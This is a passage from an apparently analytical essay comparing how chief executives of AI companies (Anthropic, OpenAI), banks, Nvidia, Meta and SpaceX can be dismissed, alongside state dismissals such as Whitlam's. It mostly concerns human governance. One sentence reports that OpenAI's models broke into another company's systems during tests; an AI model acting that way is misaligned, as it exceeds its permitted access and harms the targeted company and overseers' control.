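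Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). It is unclear whether the charter Anthropic drew up for the listing kept this rule. The rule would make little difference to a vote on his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest and a tie would leave him in office anyway. It would matter more in the weeks before such a vote. With one seat empty, Amodei and two allies could use it to pass their own proposals against the trust's three directors.

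### The founders' 50.1 per cent

The trust shares control of the board with Anthropic's founders. Seven of the founders own Founder LLC, which holds the only Class F share. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary (Class A) shares Anthropic issues. The ordinary shares split the rest. Founder control is common at recently listed technology companies, but Anthropic's founders elect only the three directors the trust does not choose.

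Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. The Amodeis would therefore need two others to agree with them. If the founders cannot form a majority, their votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. Class F ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and the founders can choose to end it after ten years.

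The founders cannot use this vote to protect Amodei by removing the trust's directors, because under Delaware law only the trust can remove them without cause. They could replace Razavi if she turned against him, since investors no longer choose who holds her seat.

Founder control would matter most after a dismissal. Altman lost his board seat along with his job in 2023, but Amodei would keep his seat as long as the founders re-elected him. A new chief executive might therefore have to report to a board that included Amodei and his sister.

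### The designated director and the staff vote

Anthropic gave its board a check on the trust. One of the four trust directors is a "designated" director. If the trustees elect someone to that seat, or remove its holder without cause, the board's nominating committee may refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) summarizes TechCrunch's account of this rule in Chinese. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), Sharma, an adviser on AI standards, also found that Anthropic's proposed charter requires additional approval for one of the trust's seats.

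The trustees therefore fully control three seats, one fewer than they need. If they elected three critics of Amodei and the designated director supported him, the vote to dismiss him would fail by three to four. The trustees could remove the designated director, but supporting the chief executive is not misconduct, so they would have to act without cause. The committee could then refer the removal to the staff, and if the staff sided with the director, Amodei would stay.

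Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choices. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but an exemption for a "controlled company" allowed her to join. Anthropic qualifies because the trust chooses most of its board, as Reuters journalists reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

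Employees will receive Class E shares, which can vote only on certain matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, so staff would presumably use them in a dispute over the designated director. The founders cannot hold them. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Class E shares have no economic value and that employees who leave for a rival lose them.

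In effect, Anthropic has turned the pressure that brought Altman back in 2023 into a formal procedure. This procedure has some advantages over a letter threatening to resign. Staff would vote before the board acted against the chief executive, so trustees would learn early whether a dismissal was likely to last. Employees could also oppose the trustees without leaving the company.

But they would be voting on a director, and many would treat the ballot as a vote on Amodei. He runs the company and, unlike the trustees, speaks to its staff all the time. A referral would also warn him that the trustees were moving against him. He could then campaign, though he could not remove the trustees first, as Kerr feared Whitlam would remove him. The trustees could avoid this only if four directors were already willing to dismiss him, because the board could then act without a change in its membership.

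### Powers short of dismissal

Anthropic's trustees have less direct power over releases than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of any model. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, Amodei and another executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed. Sharma describes one exception. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risk already posed by other developers' systems, both the board and the trust must approve the assessment. The trustees can then stop a release by withholding approval.

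For other releases they have to work through directors. Two directors the trust appears to have chosen, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required executives to leave a decision about a dangerous model to the board.

Before the listing, the trust also had a right to advance notice of certain major actions, including a sale of most of the company's shares or a transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice could give trustees time to replace directors who supported a sale, though it does not let them forbid one. Because their other powers are limited, the trustees' influence depends more on replacing directors than the foundation's influence at OpenAI does.

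### Changing or ending the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and left room to change it. It expected trustees to agree on most changes with either the board or the other shareholders. It also added "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained directors.

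For years outsiders did not know how large that majority had to be. In October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus.

According to TechCrunch, the trust will continue after the founders' control ends, until either 85 per cent of ordinary shareholders vote to end it or the trustees decide to give it up and the board approves. The 85 per cent threshold therefore still applies after the listing. It is less clear whether it also applies while the founders hold their Class F share.

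Investors would struggle to win 85 per cent of the vote. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, so the seven founders own roughly a tenth of it. Their part of the ordinary vote is larger, because strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which do not normally vote. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. Just over 15 per cent of the vote is enough to block a change, so the founders might need little help. But each founder has promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, so their ability to block a vote may shrink before Class F ends.

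Agreement between the trustees and the board may be an easier way to weaken the trust than a shareholder vote. The trustees choose most of the directors, so the two sides are less independent than they look. If the trustees came to share the executives' priorities, neither side would have much reason to object to weakening the trust.

Few people could take the trustees to court for neglecting their duties. Investors can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. At the 1.5 trillion dollar valuation KSL reported before the listing, such a stake would cost roughly 100 billion dollars, even excluding non-voting shares. The company, the voting trustees and Founder LLC can also enforce the agreement. Sharma's account mentions no public official with this right, whereas the attorneys general of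 Delaware and California can sue the directors of OpenAI's foundation.

### Is the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman made the main criticism of the trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before Anthropic published the trust's terms. He worried that shareholders could override the trustees under conditions nobody outside the company had seen. Others were still raising this objection as the listing approached. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) covered a paper that judged Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's, but objected that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

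The October filing answered much of this criticism. Investors cannot easily muster 85 per cent, and the founders control any ordinary shareholder vote. The greater threat to the trust's power now comes from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Strictly, they can do so only over one director, but that director is the fourth vote the trust needs for a majority.

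The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston reviewed the trust in 2026 and found that none of its three members at the time was a specialist in controlling AI systems, as Christiano had been. He thought national security and economic disruption were better represented. Stubbs has since joined, but Mowshowitz still considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

Judging a chief executive's honesty arguably takes different skills from judging a model's safety. The case against Altman in 2023 was mainly about honesty, and trustees like Bernanke have experience of supervising powerful institutions. But the trustees would need technical advice to tell whether a chief executive was misleading them about a model. The trust's directors, Narasimhan, Hastings and Liddell, are senior business figures and would need it too.

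Secrecy made it harder to judge the trustees' record. When Liddell joined the board, Anthropic did not say who had chosen him. loops worked out by elimination that the trust must have chosen him, while Kingston came to think Anthropic might be counting Daniela Amodei as a trust appointment. Anyone trying to check Anthropic's claim that the trust had a majority in April 2026 therefore had to guess which directors it meant. The trustees' slowness in replacing Kreps was easier to observe. Only they could fill his seat, and their delay left the trust without its majority for at least five months.

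A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post raised a different concern, that a structure could look sound on paper but fail in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board had ample legal power in 2023 but could not use it successfully. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if staff were determined to follow Amodei. Losing Class E shares would not discourage employees from joining him elsewhere, because those shares pay them nothing.

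## Banks and Nvidia: when public officials influence who runs a company

No public official can dismiss the chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic, though the attorneys general could take OpenAI's foundation to court. By contrast, Congress first let federal regulators remove bank officers in 1933, and they can still do so, though they seldom use the power on top executives. Officials can also influence who runs a company when they have no such power or choose not to use it. In 2012 the Governor of the Bank of England helped end Bob Diamond's time at Barclays, and in 2026 President Trump helped Jensen Huang return to the chip maker Nvidia.

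### The power to remove a banker

Section 1818(e) of Title 12 of the US Code gives the power to whichever federal agency supervises the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide the supervision of most others. Before removing an officer, the agency must establish three things:

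1. Misconduct: the banker broke a law, a final order or a written agreement with the regulator, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of loyalty or care to the bank.
2. Effect: because of this, the bank lost money or probably will, depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or the banker gained something.
3. Culpability: the banker was personally dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness.

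Each part can be met in more than one way, but the agency must satisfy all three. Suppose a chief executive approves a reckless loan that costs the bank a billion dollars. The loan may count as an unsound practice, and the loss is clear, but one bad decision made in good faith is neither dishonest nor a continuing disregard of risk. If the chief executive then hides the loss from the regulator, all three parts are probably met.

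The agency first serves the banker a written notice that sets out the facts it relies on. An administrative law judge normally holds a hearing 30 to 60 days later and recommends a decision, and the head of the agency then makes the final decision. The banker has 30 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The order stays in effect during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

A regulator who cannot wait for a hearing may suspend the banker at once. The suspension lasts until the case ends, although the banker has ten days to ask a federal court to lift it. The FDIC's manual reserves suspension for extreme cases, such as an immediate threat to the bank. Because the banker cannot dismiss the regulator, the agency can give notice without the risk of being dismissed first, which kept Kerr silent in 1975.

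A removal order also bars the banker from working at any other insured bank without the regulators' consent. Altman had an offer from Microsoft within days of his dismissal, and an industry-wide ban would have kept him, though not his staff, from going there. The bank's board, not the regulator, chooses the successor, but a bank in serious trouble must notify the regulator of new senior executives, and the regulator may reject them. The regulator would appoint temporary directors only if every director were suspended.

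### John Stumpf's ban

Thousands of Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the authorities announced penalties of 185 million dollars against the bank. John Stumpf, its chief executive, faced hostile questions from the Senate Banking Committee that month and resigned on 12 October.

In January 2020, more than three years after Stumpf left office, the OCC (2020) announced a settlement with him and charges against five other former executives who had not settled. Bloomberg News' *Ex-Wells Fargo bosses face US$59M in fines; Stumpf gets ban* (2020) reported that he agreed to pay 17.5 million dollars and accept a ban from the industry. The ban did not remove him from any post, since he had already left. The OCC could still act because regulators can pursue a banker for six years after he resigns.

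It was the OCC's first public step against former executives over the scandal, according to InvestmentNews' *Ex-Wells Fargo leaders face $59 million in fines over scandals*. Stumpf and two colleagues settled. In the contested cases, the OCC (2025) announced written decisions against the last three executives in January 2025, five years after bringing the charges. By then, the OCC had taken 11 such enforcement actions, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Announces 3 Enforcement Actions Against Wells Fargo Leaders*.

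A five-year process may be acceptable for punishing people who have already left. It would be a poor way to replace someone still running a bank, because that person would keep the job throughout unless the regulator also suspended them. Public anger and the threat of more hearings led Stumpf to step down in about five weeks.

### Why regulators rarely remove a bank's leaders

Nobody appears to publish a count of how many sitting heads of large banks regulators have removed. The closest evidence comes from *The Banker Removal Power* (2022), a study by the law professors Lin and Menand of how the Federal Reserve used its removal authority. They found that the Fed had never removed a senior executive from a major US bank, even though such banks had admitted to repeated lawbreaking. It mostly used the power to stop junior employees from working at other banks after their own banks had dismissed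 them.

Their finding does not cover the OCC, which supervises many of the largest banks, but Stumpf's case fits the pattern because the ban came after he had left. Lin and Menand trace part of the problem to the third step of the test. The law applies one standard of culpability to everyone from a clerk to the chief executive, even though the chief executive's job is to oversee other people's work. At a bank like Wells Fargo, an employee who forged a customer's signature would clearly have been dishonest, but to remove the chief executive, the regulator would need evidence of what he knew, how long he had known it, and how little he did about it.

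Lin and Menand want Congress to make failure of oversight a ground for removal in its own right. They argue that removing senior executives for unsound management fills gaps that neither detailed rules nor boards can cover. Their proposal would reach the people with the most power over a bank, but it would also give regulators more discretion. After any large scandal, someone could argue that better oversight would have prevented it. The present test is hard to meet partly because it protects executives from blame for everything that goes wrong beneath them.

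Regulators may have influence even when they issue no removal orders. A board that knows its regulator is unhappy may replace the chief executive before anyone drafts a notice, and the figures would not include that case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether regulators are too timid to issue orders or do not need to.

### Britain's approval rules

Britain's main control comes before a bank's chief executive starts the job, which since March 2016 has required approval from both the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. The regulators can later withdraw that approval or ban the person from the industry, but they must give written reasons, and the person can take the case to an independent tribunal. They can also penalise senior managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area of responsibility, a ground close to the one Lin and Menand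 propose. Even so, the most prominent ban followed a resignation. Jes Staley left Barclays in November 2021 after seeing the regulators' preliminary findings on how he had described his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Financial Conduct Authority announced a ban in 2023, Staley contested it, and the tribunal upheld it in 2025.

### Barclays, July 2012

An earlier version of the approval rules existed when Bob Diamond, who ran Barclays two chief executives before Staley, lost his job. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, could have started proceedings to withdraw his approval, but it did not. On 27 June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million to British and US authorities for trying to manipulate Libor, an interest rate that banks around the world used to price loans. The settlement made no finding of personal wrongdoing against Diamond.

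Marcus Agius, the chairman of Barclays, announced on 2 July that he would resign, which seemed to protect Diamond. That evening the Governor of the Bank of England, Sir Mervyn King, called Agius and another senior director, Sir Michael Rake, to a meeting and told them that Diamond no longer had the confidence of his regulators. Diamond resigned the next morning, and Agius stayed on to lead the search for a successor.

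Agius described the meeting to the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 10 July. When MPs questioned King a week later, he said he had not given Barclays an instruction, because he had no power to give one. He did lack that power, since the FSA regulated banks in 2012 and the Bank of England did not. But a bank depends on its regulators for many decisions, from approving its managers to judging how much capital it needs, so Agius could hardly have gone back to his board and treated King's message as one opinion among several.

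King was also passing on a real concern. In April the FSA's chairman, Lord Turner, had written to Agius about Barclays' pattern of seeking favourable readings of the rules. Such a pattern may be a good reason to want a new chief executive even if no single act would justify a ban. King dealt with it in one evening and left the formal decision to the company.

Diamond, however, had no written charge to answer. In formal proceedings the FSA would have had to set out its case, and he could have challenged it before a tribunal. He could also have raised the Bank of England's role in the affair. On the day he resigned, Barclays released his note of a 2008 telephone call in which Paul Tucker, a senior Bank of England official, discussed Barclays' Libor figures. Some people at Barclays had taken the call as a signal to report lower rates, though Tucker denied giving that instruction. Nothing suggests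 that King wanted Diamond gone because of the call, but an impartial tribunal would have been better placed to settle the doubt.

In its report that August, the Treasury Committee criticised almost everyone involved. It found Diamond's evidence selective and below the standard that Parliament expects. It also noted that the FSA had begun its formal investigation two years after the US authorities. Parliament could examine how Diamond had left only after the event, and it had no power to reinstate him.

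### Nvidia, November 2026

Nvidia designs the chips that most leading AI developers use to train their models. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, and no law like section 1818(e) lets an official remove its chief executive. Jensen Huang co-founded the company and had run it for 33 years when the board opened an independent investigation on Sunday 8 November 2026. The board cited reports that he had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. According to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm two days later to carry out the investigation.

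Huang resigned as chief executive and as a director on 12 November. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement. The board made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones as its first chair.

The reports concerned Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, and investigators are examining whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China in breach of US export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang does not believe she is a Chinese agent. News outlets also reported that he had relationships with two Nvidia employees. Rogelberg (2026), in *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security*, found it unclear which of the reports led to Jensen Huang's resignation.

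On 16 November, President Trump told reporters that he "would not mind" if Huang returned. The next day, according to Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, Jones told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. On Friday 20 November Trump wanted Huang to make "a big apology and go back", and on Sunday he urged the board on social media to reinstate him. The directors met that night. Mollman cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on one unnamed source, that Trump joined the meeting by telephone to argue for Huang's return.

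On Monday 23 November the board unanimously reinstated Huang, eleven days after he resigned. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead, and that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident his return posed no national security risk. The company did not name the officials or describe the information behind their view. ABC News' *Trump administration assured Nvidia Huang wasn't facing criminal charges, sources say* (2026) reported that the officials had also told the board Huang was not facing criminal charges.

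Trump claimed credit for Huang's return (Horsley, Bond and Kurtzleben, 2026, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*), and a White House spokesman called the president "totally involved". A president has reason to exaggerate his influence over a popular decision, and the board had business reasons to want Huang back. Nvidia had no clear succession plan, and as many as 60 people reported directly to him. The shares rose more than 30 per cent on the day he returned.

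But the directors had those business reasons on 17 November too, when Jones ruled out a return. The visible change by 23 November was in the government's position. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Rogelberg that the directors could have faced personal liability for poor oversight if they had not pushed Huang to resign. In her view, his return became inevitable once the government's assurances removed that danger.

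Lipton may overstate how much protection the directors received. The president can speak for the federal government, but he cannot stop shareholders from suing directors, and the assurances ABC's sources described concerned Huang rather than the board. Those assurances probably still helped the directors, who could now show that they had asked the government about the security risk before acting. Trump told CNBC that the board had requested an assurance on that point, so the influence was not entirely one-way.

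Nvidia's directors voted unanimously to endorse the chief executive before their own investigation had finished. They promised that the inquiry would continue, and they had set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and security. They also began looking for a chief compliance officer, a post the company had never had. Altman similarly returned to OpenAI before lawyers investigated his dismissal. If the findings at Nvidia are bad, the directors will have to reverse their vote.

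Within ten days, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he had known of a government investigation into Megaspeed since 2024, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang told senators that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

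Members of both parties questioned Huang's judgement, and some called for subpoenas to make Nvidia's directors testify. During the hearing Trump posted that the federal investigation into Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be allowed to continue if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Trump, who had already publicly backed Huang, was commenting on an investigation by his own administration.

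### Reasons, review and political use

The formal and informal routes differ most in what an official has to show before a chief executive's position changes.

| | Bank removal order | Barclays, 2012 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's formal power | Removal and an industry ban | None for King, though the FSA could withdraw approval | None |
| Reasons given | Written statement of facts before the hearing | Spoken to two directors in private | Trump's view was public, but the basis for the security assurance was not |
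| Who can test the reasons | A judge at a hearing, then an appeals court | MPs, afterwards | Congress, afterwards |
| Time taken | Five years in the longest Wells Fargo cases | Overnight | Seven days from Trump's first comment |

A court could not easily have reviewed King's message or Trump's assurances, because neither was an order. Diamond resigned and Nvidia's directors voted, so the companies were formally responsible for both outcomes, even though officials had done much to bring them about. A company can also cite an official's view to justify its decision, as Nvidia did, without having to show that the view was well founded.

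Politics can affect formal removal as well. The president may dismiss the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, after sending the Senate his reasons. A president could therefore press the OCC to pursue a banker he disliked or to leave an ally alone. The removal procedure gives the disliked banker some protection, because the agency must prove its case and judges can overturn the result. Bankers are better protected from politically motivated charges than the prime ministers whom Pakistan's presidents dismissed, because Pakistan's courts had no test as exact to apply. The procedure does little to stop the OCC from sparing an ally, because outsiders generally cannot force a regulator to bring a case.

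Section 1818(e) also lets a regulator remove a banker but gives it no power to tell a board whom to appoint. Informal influence has no such limit, and Trump used his to put someone back. He had also supported greater access to the Chinese market for US technology companies, which matters a great deal to Nvidia because it needs government permission to sell some of its chips there. Even if he made no threat or promise, the directors knew that their company's sales depended partly on his administration.

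There is still a good case for letting officials speak to boards, because banning all such contact would leave directors less informed. Nvidia's directors could not have judged the intelligence about Alice Huang for themselves, and Barclays' directors needed to know that the bank's regulators had lost patience. But a board hears facts and pressure in the same conversation, often from someone who can help or harm the company in other ways.

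An official who expects a formal case to take years is more tempted to telephone the chairman instead, and the call has influence partly because the formal powers exist. A faster power of suspension can reduce that temptation if the official must give written reasons and the executive can quickly challenge them in court. US bank regulators already have such a power, but they can use it only when there is a threat to the bank or its depositors. It is not clear that either Diamond's record or Huang's relationship would have met that test.

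## Where the comparison between a state and an AI company fails

The table applies the six questions to each formal power of dismissal. It leaves out Barclays and Nvidia, where officials influenced the outcome without having any such power.

| Case | Who holds it? | Ground | Warning | Successor | Who reviews? | Can the leader remove the holder first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1975 | Governor-General | Failure to obtain supply | None | Opposition leader, as caretaker | Voters, after 32 days | Yes, through the Queen |
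| New South Wales, 1932 | Governor | Ordering officials to break federal law | 17 hours, in writing | Opposition leader | Voters, after 29 days | Only if the British government agreed |
| Tuvalu, 2013 | Governor-General | Disputed, but the government's side was blocking a confidence vote | Apparently none | Opposition leader, as caretaker | Parliament, the next day | Yes, through the Queen |
| Pakistan, 1988 to 1996 | President | President's opinion that constitutional government had broken down | None required | Caretaker whom the president chose | Courts, and voters within 90 days | Not easily |
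| OpenAI, 2023 | Board, where four of six directors agreed | Lack of candour | None | Two interim chief executives in three days | Nobody, until after he returned | Only by changing the board |
| OpenAI since 2025 | Two-thirds of the company's outside directors, whom the foundation can replace | None needed | None required | Board's choice | Attorneys general could sue the foundation's directors | No, though he has a vote on the foundation's board |
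| Anthropic | Majority of the board, where the trust elects four of seven | None needed | None required | Board's choice | Staff, if the trust changes one particular director | No, because the founders elect only three directors |
| US banks | Federal regulator | Misconduct, effect and culpability | Written notice before a hearing | Bank's choice | Federal appeals court | No |

The dismissals of Whitlam, Lang and Telavi all lasted. In each case the successor had his own reasons to complete the change, and within about a month voters or members of parliament decided who should govern. People outside the dispute could also check the grounds for dismissal, which were that the Senate had not passed the budget, that Lang had not withdrawn his circular and that Tuvalu's parliament had not voted.

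When OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in 2023, their first choice of successor tried to bring him back, nobody else was due to decide the matter, and their reason was a pattern of conversations that few people had witnessed. Pakistan's presidents, by contrast, could appoint a willing caretaker and had to hold an election, and three of their four dismissals stood. But the legal ground for dismissal depended on the president's own opinion, and presidents used it against one government after another.

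Warning and security of tenure fit the pattern less well. Game warned Lang and Kerr did not warn Whitlam, yet both dismissals lasted. Pakistan's presidents were much harder to remove than Kerr, but they abused their power more.

This pattern comes from only a few cases, chosen because they were dramatic and left good records. Ordinary boards replace chief executives without referring the decision to anyone, and many of those changes cause no trouble. All the lasting dismissals above also happened in states, and an AI company differs from a state in ways that affect each part of the pattern.

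### No voters to decide

The election of December 1975 let voters, whom neither Kerr nor Whitlam controlled, make the decision. An AI company has no equivalent group. Shareholders vote in proportion to their money, and OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust exist partly to keep shareholders from having final control. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but there is no way for all of humanity to vote on who leads the company.

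Employees know the company best, but many of them own shares in it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites a law review note that calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders" because they are likely to care more about profit than about the mission. Employees also work for the chief executive whose job is in question.

A company could still fix a date and a procedure for a staff vote, as Anthropic has done for disputes over one of its directors. But the vote would show only what the staff wanted, which may differ from what is good for everyone else.

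### Staff and suppliers who can leave

Altman's dismissal failed largely because OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft, whereas few Australians could leave the country over Whitlam's dismissal. Fried and Reiter think the prospect of departures also restrains directors who never try to dismiss anyone. If directors stop a project because it is too dangerous, its engineers may take the work to a rival or start their own company. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who supplied the case against Altman, both left OpenAI to found AI companies. According to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), neither gave the new company a body like OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust.

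Outside suppliers of money and computing power can also take sides, as Microsoft did. Whitlam faced a milder version of this problem. The banks' reluctance to lend made his plan to govern without a budget less credible, but no bank could have moved the Australian government's work to another country.

Employees' freedom to leave makes a dismissal at a company easier to reverse. It also gives them a remedy that citizens lack, since researchers who distrust a chief executive can go elsewhere without waiting for the board. If enough of them leave, the board may have to replace the chief executive anyway.

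### An ordinary power, and no leader of the opposition

A reserve power is controversial because the person who uses it overrides an elected government. Whitlam had won a majority in the House of Representatives, and Kerr had to explain why that was not enough to keep Whitlam in office. Altman had no such mandate, since OpenAI's board had appointed him, and dismissing him was part of the board's normal work.

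For this reason, a company can reasonably let its directors dismiss a chief executive without listing grounds, although Australians have argued for decades about Kerr's grounds for dismissing Whitlam. The closer equivalent of a reserve power is the power of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust to change the directors. Both bodies normally leave others to run the company, as a Governor-General leaves ministers to govern. If either used its power to remove a chief executive, it would be overriding a board that was content with that person.

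Directors would also have more trouble finding a replacement. Fraser had led the opposition since March 1975 and could form a ministry at once, and Australians already knew him as the alternative prime minister. A company has no opposition, and the people who know its work well enough to run it are mostly executives whom the chief executive has promoted. Outsiders may not have the staff's trust. Boards do plan for succession, and Meta's directors, for example, are responsible for doing so. But a plan for an orderly retirement may not work for a dismissal, because the intended successor could side with the chief executive.

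### Harm to people outside the company

Australians who suffered under a bad government could vote against it, and they would have had that chance within about two years whatever Kerr did. An AI company could harm people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, many of them in other countries. These people have no vote, and Delaware law gives them no claim on the directors. Fried and Reiter point out that directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit.

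People outside an AI company have no later election to wait for, which makes the argument for an outside dismissal power stronger than any Kerr could offer. But it also means that whoever holds the power cannot ask them afterwards whether the dismissal was right. The December 1975 election was at least an imperfect test of Kerr's judgement, while trustees who dismissed a chief executive to protect humanity would have to rely on their own view of what humanity needed.

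Dismissing a prime minister also changes the government of the whole country, whereas dismissing a chief executive changes the leadership of one developer among several. Fried and Reiter argue that mission directors at one or two companies do little good if rivals take up the profitable work those companies abandon. They cite a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report on Anthropic's practice of pausing work on potentially dangerous models. Anthropic said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

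Removing one company's leader may therefore slow that company without making the world much safer. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from a company's own carelessness. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during tests in July 2026, and a more careful chief executive could prevent something like that whatever its rivals did.

### Chief executives who control the votes

A founder can own a majority of a company's votes, which a prime minister cannot do in parliament. At Meta, which develops its own AI models, each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share carries one. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, shows that on 1 April its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controlled 99.8 per cent of the Class B shares. This gave him 60.8 per cent of all votes with about 13.5 per cent of the shares.

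Meta's other eleven directors could, in principle, dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive. But all twelve seats come up for election every year, so by the next annual meeting he could vote out anyone who had opposed him. As a "controlled company", Meta need not have a majority of independent directors. It has chosen to have one, but those directors owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes.

Zuckerberg could also keep some influence after losing his majority, because directors elected with his votes could stay on. If Class B shares ever carry less than half of the votes, Meta's board will automatically switch to staggered three-year terms, and only the board will be able to fill vacancies.

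Other shareholders have tried to change this. A proposal on the two classes of shares won 26.5 per cent of the vote at the 2026 meeting, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, more than two-thirds of the other votes were in favour. Meta's board opposed the proposal, arguing that the present structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

Elon Musk has a stronger position at SpaceX, which bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and listed its shares that June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated that Musk would hold about 82.3 per cent of the votes if the banks selling the shares used their option to buy more, and SpaceX (2026) later confirmed that they had. Musk also owns most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board by themselves.

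SpaceX went further by restricting dismissal itself. Wang and Binnie of Reuters quoted a clause under which Musk can lose his board seat, or his posts as chief executive and chairman, only "by the vote of Class B holders". The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told them that boards usually decide whether to dismiss a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace directors. According to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), only Musk can remove himself from these posts while he holds most of the Class B shares. Class B shares sold by other holders become ordinary shares unless Musk buys them, so his proportion of the class is likely to grow.

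Neither board could expect to win a dispute with its chief executive, but Meta's directors could still dismiss Zuckerberg and explain why, which would force him to replace them in public. SpaceX's directors cannot do that to Musk. SpaceX's shareholders would also find it hard to go to court. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, objected in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) to a rule that only holders of at least 3 per cent of the shares could sue the directors on the company's behalf. It also wanted the extra votes to end within seven years unless each class of shares agreed to extend them. SpaceX's filing set no time limit.

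A founder can usually write the rules for their own dismissal before outside investors arrive, but an Australian prime minister cannot, because changing the Constitution requires a referendum. A power to dismiss a founder who controls the votes therefore exists only if the founder accepts it or the law imposes it. Anthropic's founders accepted such a power when the company created its trust.

### Fried's objection and the Ben & Jerry's dispute

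Fried and Reiter doubt that a body like Anthropic's trust is a good solution. They describe the people who run such bodies as "agents without principals", meaning that they act on others' behalf but nobody can replace them if they do it badly. Their argument has four steps:

1. The company raises money from investors who want a profit.
2. It then lets people who choose their own successors decide how much profit to give up for the mission.
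3. Nobody can measure benefit to society as easily as profit, so the company cannot reward these people for achieving it.
4. With neither rewards nor the threat of removal to guide them, they may do too little, or they may do so much that they damage both the investors and the mission.

Critics had usually worried that such directors would do too little, and Fried and Reiter add that they may do too much. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed on an 11-member board in which nine directors would choose their own successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

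For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. The directors claimed one success in 2008, when Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after they objected.

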